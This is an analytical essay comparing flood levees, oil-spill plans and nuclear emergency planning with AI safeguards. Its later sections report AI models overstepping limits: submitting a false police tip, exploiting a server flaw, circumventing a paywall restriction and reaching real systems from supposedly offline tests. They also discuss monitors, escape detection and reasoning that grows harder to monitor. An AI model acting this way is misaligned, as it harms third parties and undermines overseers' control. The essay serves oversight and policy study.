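Better sirens on the Guadalupe River should save lives in the next flood. They might also lead people to put more cabins beside the water, and a flood that came too fast for the sirens would then reach more people. The offset claim assumes that somebody decides how much added hazard to accept in return for added protection. Behind levees, people have often taken on more hazard without anyone making that decision. With oil wells and nuclear reactors, somebody does decide, usually after reading an emergency plan.

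### The levee effect

In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, the American geographer Gilbert White (1945) doubted that levees and dams protect people as well as their builders expect. He wrote that flood losses "are largely acts of man" (quoted in the Natural Hazards Center's biography of him). The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many American levees, summarises the reasoning: flood works occasionally fail, and they can increase the damage if unsuspecting people risk their lives and money on the land behind them.

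A levee stops the small and medium floods that used to come every few years. Newcomers never learn that the land behind it used to flood, and builders put up houses there. A flood big enough to top the levee then covers streets instead of fields. Researchers call this the levee effect. Something similar happens in forests, where putting out every small fire leaves more fuel for a large one.

Over three centuries, New Orleans had made itself slightly safer from floods and hurricanes. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina's storm surge broke through the levees and floodwalls and flooded most of the city. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, attributes the unprecedented losses to two paradoxes. In the "safe development paradox", the federal government's efforts to make hazardous areas safer greatly increased the potential for catastrophic damage.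 In the "local government paradox", local officials do too little to limit vulnerability, although their own citizens suffer most in a disaster.

The two paradoxes reinforce each other. The federal government helped pay for flood defences, flood insurance and disaster relief, so a city that allowed building on low land could collect taxes on the new property while others covered part of the eventual loss. Burby's argument explains why so much property stood in the water's path, but not why the floodwalls broke, some of them before the water reached the top.

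### How much building follows a levee

The levee effect is hard to measure because governments often build levees where they already expect a town to grow. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) tries to account for this by comparing changes in the rate of house-building after a new levee with changes in areas without one. It finds that new levees raised the rate by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but faded with time.

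Other evidence suggests that governments can control the effect. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, which measures the effect across the United States, credits legislation with reversing the acceleration of building behind levees. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) describes a study of floodplains in general. It found that only a small share of new housing has gone up on floodplains since about 2000, even though many American cities stand on rivers or coasts and buyers pay more to live near water.

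That study is weaker evidence about levees than about floodplains. Official flood maps often leave out land behind an approved levee, so a count based on them can miss the houses there. The same maps help decide who must buy flood insurance. Longenecker's thesis on eight American cities, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, found that levees were associated with more property value at risk and with the end of compulsory insurance. A household behind a levee may therefore be more vulnerable as well as more exposed, because it has no insurance to pay for rebuilding.

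Levees are sometimes built to encourage construction. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016), Nicholas Pinter, an earth scientist at the University of California, Davis, says this was the purpose of the levees in Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento. They were meant to bring in billions of dollars of construction, which he says most floodplain managers would advise against. The planners knowingly accepted more exposure because they expected the levees to protect it. The offset claim applies the same reasoning to hazard.

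### The break-even point

Suppose a levee cuts the expected yearly loss per house by 60%. Each house now loses 40% as much as before, so the town's total loss returns to its original level once there are 2.5 times as many houses:

2.5 × 0.4 = 1

If protection removes a fraction c of the loss per house, growth cancels the saving when the number of houses reaches this multiple of the original:

1 / (1 − c)

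| Cut in expected loss per house | Growth in houses that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

A levee can still prevent much of the loss after a town reaches the break-even point. Suppose the town would have grown by 2% a year without a levee and grows by 3% with one, roughly the difference that Georgic and Klaiber found. After 31 years it has 2.5 times as many houses, and its expected loss is back to its pre-levee level. Without the levee, it would still have grown to about 1.85 times its original size, with every house unprotected, and its expected loss would have risen by 85%. So the levee still prevents nearly half the loss, even though the extra building has offset part of its protection.

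Each flood can also become harder to handle, even if average annual damage stays the same. Suppose the levee achieves its 60% cut by making floods rarer, so that one comes every 25 years instead of every 10. Before the levee, each flood damages 1,000 houses, or 100 a year on average. Once the town has grown to 2,500 houses, each flood damages all of them, which is still 100 a year. But if the emergency services can help only 1,000 households at a time, 1,500 now have to wait, and because floods are rarer, few responders will have worked in one before.

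The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. If better monitoring cuts the expected harm per user by 60%, total expected harm returns to its old level when 2.5 times as many people use the system. If a regulator also cites the monitoring as a reason to approve a model that is twice as hazardous, expected harm per user is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of what it was, and a 25% increase in use brings the total back to its old level. Whether safeguards attract users, as levees attract houses, is a separate question, since people adopt AI for many other reasons. But growth in use raises total expected harm whatever its cause.

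### Who gains from the protection

Protection can also move harm from one group to another. UC Davis describes research by Pinter's team on the Sny Island levee, which runs beside the Mississippi. The levee prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee also sends water elsewhere by keeping it off the protected land. In the team's models, this raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet.

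An official who looked only at the total would consider the project a success, even though people in Hannibal would face a worse flood because of a levee that protects somebody else's fields. Pinter says the developers took the profits at Natomas.

This matters for the offset claim because a formula with one number for risk treats a loss in Hannibal as cancelled by a larger gain on the farms, even if the farmers never compensate the town. The same problem arises when an AI company earns money from a more capable model and a hospital that never bought it pays to recover from an attack.

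### Hazards that somebody chooses

People don't choose natural hazards such as earthquakes, and governments don't have to decide each year whether to permit them. Disaster policy therefore works mainly on exposure, vulnerability and capacity, by keeping people off fault lines, strengthening buildings and training rescue crews. It can sometimes reduce the hazard itself, as when a dam reduces a flood before it reaches anyone.

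People choose whether to build a reactor, drill an oil well or release an AI model. They can also choose a smaller reactor, an easier well or a less dangerous model. Japan, by contrast, builds better rescue services in response to a hazard it can't prevent. A company that uses good rescue services to justify creating a new hazard needs a further argument, because it could have reduced the hazard instead.

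Chemical engineers have turned this into a method called inherently safer design. Trevor Kletz, a British engineer, promoted it in the 1970s with the slogan that what you don't have can't leak. Designers first try to do without a dangerous substance. If they can't, they try to keep less of it, replace it with something milder, use it at lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that operators make fewer mistakes. They turn to walls, alarms and safety procedures only after that, and to emergency response last.

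The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, shows why the order matters. A leak of methyl isocyanate gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The plant made the gas to use in producing pesticide and stored it in bulk for convenience. A smaller stock would have limited the disaster even if every alarm and valve had failed.

Emergency response comes last because it is the measure most likely to be missing on the day. Compare two systems with the same expected harm:

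| | Potential harm | Uncontained share | Expected harm | Harm if the response fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger hazard, better response | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| Smaller hazard, weaker response | 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |

The two systems get the same rating under the formula, but the first does twice as much harm if responders are overwhelmed, asleep or hit by the same event. The benefit of a smaller hazard also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

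For an AI developer, removing the hazard could mean leaving dangerous material out of a model's training or not connecting the model to tools it doesn't need. Monitoring users for misuse would rank lower. The method has limits, because the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and one developer's restraint may only delay access until others offer the same ability. Substitutes also have hazards of their own. Kletz's rule would allow powerful models, as it allows chemical plants, but it requires the company to show that it has looked for a safer way to get the same benefit before it relies on anyone's capacity to cope.

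### BP's plan for the Gulf

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and oil began to pour from the well. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), revised the previous June, described the company's preparations for a spill.

BP claimed far more capacity to remove oil than it needed. UNB Libraries' *Deepwater Horizon/BP Oil Spill* gives the company's worst case for the well as 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the actual flow. BP said it could remove three times that worst case. The figures for what crews recovered come from PBS, which cites the *Washington Post*, and run to early July 2010, when about 2 million barrels had flowed into the Gulf.

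| | Barrels of oil |
|---|---|
| BP's worst case for the well | 162,000 a day |
| Removal capacity BP claimed | 491,721 a day |
| Oil skimmed, on average | Under 900 a day |
| Oil skimmed in total | 67,143 |
| Oil burned in total | 238,095 |
| Oil captured at the well in total | About 632,410 |

BP erred on the side of caution by overestimating the hazard by a factor of nearly three. But the crews skimmed less than a five-hundredth of what BP had said they could. This comparison may be partly unfair to BP, because crews couldn't skim oil that had already been burned or captured, but well over a million barrels remained. PBS lists slow emergency workers, inadequate equipment, untrained crews and bad weather among the reasons for the poor result.

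A careful reader could have found some of the plan's problems beforehand. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) points out that BP listed less than 300,000 barrels of storage, which skimming at the claimed rate would have filled in about 15 hours. Elsewhere in the plan, BP gave a different skimming capacity, 339,207 barrels a day. The company also planned to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and listed as an emergency responder a biologist who had been dead for years. There is no sign that the Coast Guard or the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, questioned BP's assumptions.

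The most serious gap was at the well. According to an account of the response published by IADC, an association of drilling contractors, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months. More skimmers would not have shortened that delay. Within a week of the explosion, BP's engineers began adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new devices to contain the oil. Capture at the well eventually accounted for most of the oil recovered, so improvisation helped more than the skimming BP had promised. This supports the case for general resourcefulness, but nobody could have estimated how much it would help before the spill.

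If regulators had let BP drill a more dangerous well because of the 491,721 figure, they would have accepted a real hazard in return for skimming that never happened. BP later paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, compensation and clean-up bills, but only after the harm was done. The people who fished and lived along the coast had never agreed to rely on BP's plan.

### Plans that reassure

In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans like this "fantasy documents". Companies and governments use them to convince people that experts have a dangerous system under control, although the plans have little or no basis in experience.

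The idea came from the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, recalls finding in the public library at Valdez, Alaska, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have plans. In one example, it divided up a spill of 4,000 barrels as follows:

| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
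|---|---|
| Weathers or evaporates | 400 |
| Skimmers collect it | 1,000 |
| Disperses | 1,000 |
| Reaches the shore, where crews recover it | 1,500 |
| Escapes recovery | 100 |

The industry claimed that only 2.5% of the oil would escape. Clarke would count recovering 20% as a success and says no response to an open-water spill had ever achieved that. The industry also claimed it could deal with a spill 50 times as large, at 8.4 million gallons (200,000 barrels). Planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where recovery is possible, and applied them with little change to a large one. Clarke suspected BP had done much the same by treating deep water like shallow water, but did not yet have the evidence.

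Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, considers its key contribution to be its explanation of how organisations turn an uncertainty they can't measure into a risk that sounds acceptable, by comparing a rare disaster with a familiar one. Electricity companies, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked after storms, which they deal with regularly. An AI company could make the same mistake if it used its experience with stolen passwords as evidence that it could contain a model acting against its instructions.

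In Guillén's account of the book, these plans arise from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups. They need not be deliberate lies. A regulator who insists on a plan for something nobody knows how to manage will probably get one, and both sides may come to believe it.

It is less certain that fantasy documents make accidents more likely. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on this. In some parts of the book, Clarke says the plans have no effect on an organisation's daily work. Towards the end, he says they make people less vigilant and weaken prevention, because staff think a good plan is ready if something goes wrong. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wants better evidence for it. Clarke also describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so he is not arguing against planning as such.

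A plan can affect a licensing decision even if it has no effect on the staff. In an article on the Shoreham nuclear plant, Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. Organisations that do this are making the offset claim with a plan in place of the capacity.

### Shoreham

Long Island is narrow and crowded, and most of its road traffic to the mainland must pass through New York City. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began planning a nuclear plant at Shoreham, on the north shore, in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late. By then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required a tested emergency plan before a plant could run at full power. The Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that state and local officials refused to approve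 a plan, arguing that nobody could safely evacuate the island during a nuclear accident.

LILCO tried to supply the missing capacity itself by setting up an emergency organisation staffed mostly by its own employees. The federal government scheduled an exercise for 13 February 1986. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a memo by the White House lawyer who is now Chief Justice, reports that federal officials were to "stand in" for local ones because Suffolk County would not take part, and that the county responded by making it a crime to play a local official in the test.

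Papers filed with the memo show that such a test could prove little. The NRC told the county that the stand-ins would not make decisions, take command or perform any local official's duties. Evaluators would inspect facilities, plans and communications but would not deal with the public. The exercise might have shown whether LILCO's staff could brief a county official, but not whether police would direct traffic for a plan their own government opposed, or whether residents would follow it.

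But the refusal doesn't prove that evacuation was impossible. Roberts notes that the county was resisting any plan and any test, which is different from raising specific objections. The NRC told the county that communities around the country's other nuclear plants, more than 100 of them, had taken part in exercises. Some opponents of the plant would probably have rejected a perfect plan. LILCO had also lost the public's trust in an ordinary emergency, when a 1985 storm left parts of eastern Long Island without electricity for up to two weeks, according to Long Island Press.

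In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in emergency planning. Early in 1989 LILCO agreed to give up the Shoreham plant, which had cost $5.3 billion, for one dollar. The NRC licensed the plant about six weeks later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, but it never supplied any electricity. Richard Kessel, who later led the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made the deal.

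The local governments won, but the licensing rules didn't give them a lasting veto. When their refusal blocked the plant, the NRC changed the rule. The same could happen to a rule that lets AI developers count a hospital's or a city's capacity to cope. If the hospital says it can't cope, a regulator under pressure may find a way to approve the system anyway.

Shoreham also shows how expensive it can be to ask late. LILCO had nearly finished the plant before anyone settled whether its neighbours would help in an emergency, so their refusal wasted billions. Under the deal, LILCO could raise its customers' rates by 5% a year for three years, so the people the officials wanted to protect from an accident paid for much of the mistake. An AI regulator can avoid some of this by asking responders whether they would help before a company has trained the model, when changing plans still costs little.

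### Emergency planning as a separate layer

The NRC's rules for other reactors treat capacity more carefully than either BP's plan or the Shoreham exercise did. Since 1980, they have required two emergency planning zones around each large reactor. Authorities prepare to protect people from a radioactive plume within about 10 miles of the plant, and to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people within about 50 miles.

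The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) explains where these distances came from. A federal task force considered basing the zones on risk, cost-effectiveness or the consequences of a range of accidents. It chose consequences, so a company couldn't avoid planning by arguing that a bad accident was improbable. NRC staff later described this basis as consistent with defence in depth.

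Under this approach, an adequate plan is a condition of the licence, but training more bus drivers doesn't allow the operator to build a weaker containment building. Capacity therefore has a much more limited role than in the offset claim.

The rule that took effect on 18 December 2023 gives smaller and newer kinds of reactor an alternative. The operator calculates how far from the plant the public could receive a dose above 10 millisieverts (1 rem) in the 96 hours after a release. The calculation accounts for how likely an accident is, how much radioactive material would escape, how quickly, and in what weather. The emergency zone is the area where people could exceed that dose and would need prompt protection planned in advance. If the possible release is small enough, the zone could end at the plant's fence.

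The NRC had applied the principle before the rule, allowing 5-mile zones for three small reactors, including Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant. The rule adds a general method that applies to many designs and relies on performance in drills and exercises. Operators must also analyse any nearby facility that could interfere with the emergency plan, which is a way of looking for shared failures.

A designer who reduces the hazard can have a smaller emergency plan. This is the reverse of the offset claim, which would let a designer with a bigger plan have a larger hazard. The NRC does license large reactors that have large plans, so a supporter of offsetting could argue, with some justification, that both describe the same relationship between hazard and plan size. But a large reactor must also meet its own safety requirements in full, and its plan has to pass an exercise before the reactor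 runs at full power.

Scaling the plan to the hazard has a weakness, because the same analysis that finds a reactor safe also determines how far the emergency zone extends. If the analysts have missed a type of accident, the plant may have no defence against it and the people outside the zone no plan for it. The assumption at Fukushima that a long power failure need not be considered shows that a whole industry can share such a mistake. A fixed 10-mile zone is crude and sometimes wasteful, but it doesn't depend on the analysts being right about the reactor.

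An AI regulator who scaled emergency preparation to a developer's own test results would depend on those tests in the same way.

### What the NRC now proposes

The 2023 rule is still in force, and the NRC wants to extend it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026), dated 1 July, announces a proposal to make the scaled approach available to every type of reactor, including the large ones that the 2023 rule excluded. Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC expected to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On 22 October the agency finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it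 as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's 2025 order to speed up licensing, so the emergency-planning proposal was still pending then.

The NRC's proposal would keep the central requirement, a reasonable assurance that authorities can and will protect people in a radiological emergency. It would also allow more flexibility in exercises before a plant starts up, systems for alerting the public and changes to emergency plans, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC regards the requirements it would relax as less important for safety, and unnecessary requirements do have drawbacks. Evacuations can themselves hurt people, and the agency wants protective actions to do "more benefit than harm". But exercises and alerts also test whether a plan works in practice, as the phone alerts in Valencia and Texas did.

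Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the package would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified them, though the NRC would still prefer sites with few people nearby. This would come close to formalizing the levee effect, because once engineers design safer reactors, the regulator would consider siting them near more people.

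That may be a reasonable choice. If a new design cuts the expected harm per neighbour by 90%, a site with five times as many neighbours still has half the expected harm of the old one. But the 90% figure would come mostly from analysis, because a new design has little operating history. Everyone on the grid would get the electricity, while only people living near the reactor would have to leave home if the analysis were wrong.

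## When may capacity count, and does AI oversight in 2026 qualify?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operator of a large reactor to test its emergency plan before the reactor runs at full power. AI regulators have no comparable rule for deciding when capacity is good enough to count in favour of a more hazardous system. Past disasters suggest six tests that could form one. No agency has adopted them, but each corresponds to a way capacity has failed the people relying on it.

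If the response to a system failed a test, the regulator would give no credit for the response but could still approve the system. Suppose a developer expects a system to do up to $200 million of harm and says responders would prevent 80% of it. If the response passes, the regulator weighs $40 million of harm against the benefits. If it fails, the regulator weighs the full $200 million and may still find that the benefits outweigh the harm.

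### Six tests

| Test | A past failure | Evidence a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity exists now | BP's spill plan listed a biologist who had been dead for years | Staff in post, working backups, signed contracts |
| It has worked under a load like the one expected | Texas power plants froze at temperatures their owners said they could withstand | Results from real incidents, or from exercises hard enough to fail |
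| It acts before most of the harm is done | Valencia's phone alert came when water was already in the streets | The measured time from the start of the harm to an effective response |
| It does not fail for the same reasons as the hazard | One earthquake cut Fukushima's outside power and caused the flood that ruined its generators | Results from testing all the safeguards on the same attacks |
| It reaches those who would be harmed | Volunteers received reports of software flaws that they had no time to repair | Agreement from the hospitals, banks or towns concerned |
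| The harm can be repaired | The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people | A way to restore what people lost, and somebody obliged to pay for it |

A regulator can still recognise planned capacity by approving a release that takes effect only once the new response team is in place.

The load test is harder to meet for AI than for most machines. Engineers can estimate how often a power network will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't carry over. Nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways its designers never listed. The paper recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. That is sensible, but bands that wide can hide a doubling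 of hazard or capacity. A regulator therefore needs to see the whole response working. A preparedness index can't replace that evidence, because the pandemic scores revealed little about differences between similar countries.

AI also gives more reason to suspect shared causes, because a model pursuing its own goal might look for the weak point in its safeguards, as criminals do.

A developer can quickly switch off a model running on its own computers, which protects everyone from further harm. But switching it off doesn't restore a hospital's records if the model has already damaged them. The hospital may never have been a customer, so the reach test has to cover people with no connection to the developer.

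The repair test only stops a developer from using the response to justify a harm that the response can't put right. It doesn't rule out everything that could kill someone. Regulators approve medicines and cars that will kill a few people because such deaths are rare and the benefits are large, not because emergency care can reverse the deaths.

### Why one failure is enough

It would be easy to score a response on each test and average the results. Suppose a team is on duty 90% of the time, arrives early enough in 90% of cases, can reach 90% of the people affected and succeeds with 90% of those it reaches. Its average score is 90%. But it has to do all four things at once, and if the four are independent, it helps only about two thirds of the time:

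0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If the same team always arrives too late, it helps nobody, yet its average score is still 67.5%. So it is better to require the response to pass every test than to average the scores.

The formula that divides by capacity has the same problem. In one hypothetical deployment, an AI agent approves bank transfers, and criminals learn to trick it and move the money out of reach. In another, an agent calculates welfare benefits and starts underpaying people. Both systems get the same scores, and responding to either failure takes 48 hours.

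| | Bank transfers | Welfare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 8 | 8 |
| Vulnerability | 3 | 3 |
| Capacity | 4 | 4 |
| Formula score (hazard × vulnerability / capacity) | 6 | 6 |
| Time the harm takes | 6 hours | 20 days |
| Time before the response takes effect | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Harm done by then, if it builds up evenly | 100% | 10% |

The bank's response fails because the money has been gone for 42 hours. Doubling the team would cut the bank's formula score to 3 without saving any money. The team would have to act within three hours to stop even half the theft.

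Gates create awkward borderline cases. A response that takes two hours and 59 minutes would pass and one that takes two minutes longer would fail, although the two are almost equally useful. Developers will argue about where the line belongs, but arguing about a measurable delay is better than arguing about what a capacity score of 4 means.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

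These stages resemble two of the forms of supervision that *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes. In the first, which the paper recommends for medium and high risks, a person takes an active part in each decision. In the second, which it recommends for low risks, the system works alone while people watch and step in when necessary. Utah moves from the first to the second while the creams and the kind of patient stay the same, so it is counting on the early patients to show that the risk is low.

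The early patients can show this for common errors. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among n patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A fault that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of not appearing in the first 500.

The pilot easily meets the first test, because the AI can't issue its first prescriptions without a physician's approval. It can also meet the load test, because the physician works with real patients and can record every correction.

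The response becomes slower as the pilot goes on. At first the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, but by the last stage a mistake may continue for weeks. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and makes the same mistake in 2% of them, while the physician checks 20. The physician has about a one in three chance of catching the mistake in any given week, so on average it would continue for three weeks and affect about 12 patients. That is tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, because most patients would notice the irritation and stop using the cream well before the physician found the pattern.

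Oversight is weakest where the physician is likely to miss the same errors as the AI. Both may miss a pregnancy or an allergy if the patient doesn't mention it. A physician who has approved dozens of sensible prescriptions may also stop looking closely at the next one. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ben Green's argument that people can't supervise as well as oversight policies expect, and that these policies then make faulty systems look respectable. Utah could test the physician's review by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions and counting how many the physician catches.

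Help can reach the patients because the company knows who they are and any pharmacist or doctor can treat a reaction. Most of the likely harm is also repairable. So the response qualifies for some credit, with reservations about shared failures and rare harms.

But the short list of creams does more for safety than the physician does. Suppose Utah let the AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, because the weekly checks had gone well. That would be a true offset, but it would fail because the checks would often come too late to prevent irreparable harm.

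### What keeps the risk from frontier models low

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can write software, search the web and carry out long tasks, so nobody can list their possible harms the way Utah could for a few creams. The best public evidence on whether their safeguards deserve credit comes from reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the company's models up to 15 July.

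Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low in February. Its argument relies heavily on judgments about the models themselves. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a misalignment, it considers the catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

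Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

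This almost directly answers the offset claim. A developer can take credit for oversight only if the risk is low because the oversight works. If the risk is low because the model can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as the model improves. METR published its review 97 days after the last date the report covered. At the pace METR measures on its own tests, the length of tasks that leading models can complete would have nearly doubled in that time.

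Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had deeper access when it studied another danger, that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review has therefore improved Anthropic's account of the risk, which is useful but does not itself contain the harm.

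Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. Either would both increase the hazard and make the monitoring less reliable.

### Months to find a mistake

The timing test has been a particular problem. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip there. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter removed the tip as spam before any detective saw it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS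 News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

An ordinary spam filter was the defence that worked. It acted immediately, without Anthropic having to notice anything. But its designers had built it to catch junk, and a more convincing tip might have reached a detective and wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

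Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the case as one of several kinds of unintended action on real websites. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or found a way around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is the most reliable of these measures, because it limits what a misbehaving model can reach and doesn't rely on anyone catching the model in time.

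An earlier and more serious group of incidents took even longer to find. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

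Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This thorough search makes it less likely that many incidents remain hidden. Still, one Claude model was checking the work of others, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed in both the original test and the review. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, which is a small example of a common-cause failure.

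Overseers can themselves add to the exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then standard in its cyber testing, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

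Some safeguards have since become much faster. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now automatically checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The check blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. That would pass the timing test for the cases it recognises. Passing the load test would require evidence of how many real attempts it catches, including those by models more capable than the ones it was built for.

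Even a fast monitor helps only when it is running. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, includes unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It also mentions training in which a grader could see a model's written reasoning. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade, which makes the reasoning less useful for later monitoring. In that case, training that can make a model harder to trust would also make it harder to monitor.

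### Assessors, auditors and public institutes

Outside oversight of AI companies grew quickly in the last months of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

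Anthropic let METR freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help rival developers move faster, which is a real danger. The redactions matter because outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

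Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close ties to the industry and has only the authority Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since bank supervisors have legal powers. The criticism of METR's independence is less persuasive as a prediction of how METR will behave, because its October review was blunt. METR's request for transcripts also led Anthropic to the incident it had missed, so outside assessors can improve detection even without the power to stop anything.

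The US government wants more companies to have outside checks. Under a voluntary White House accord signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In early December most of this capacity had been promised but did not yet exist, and the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards.

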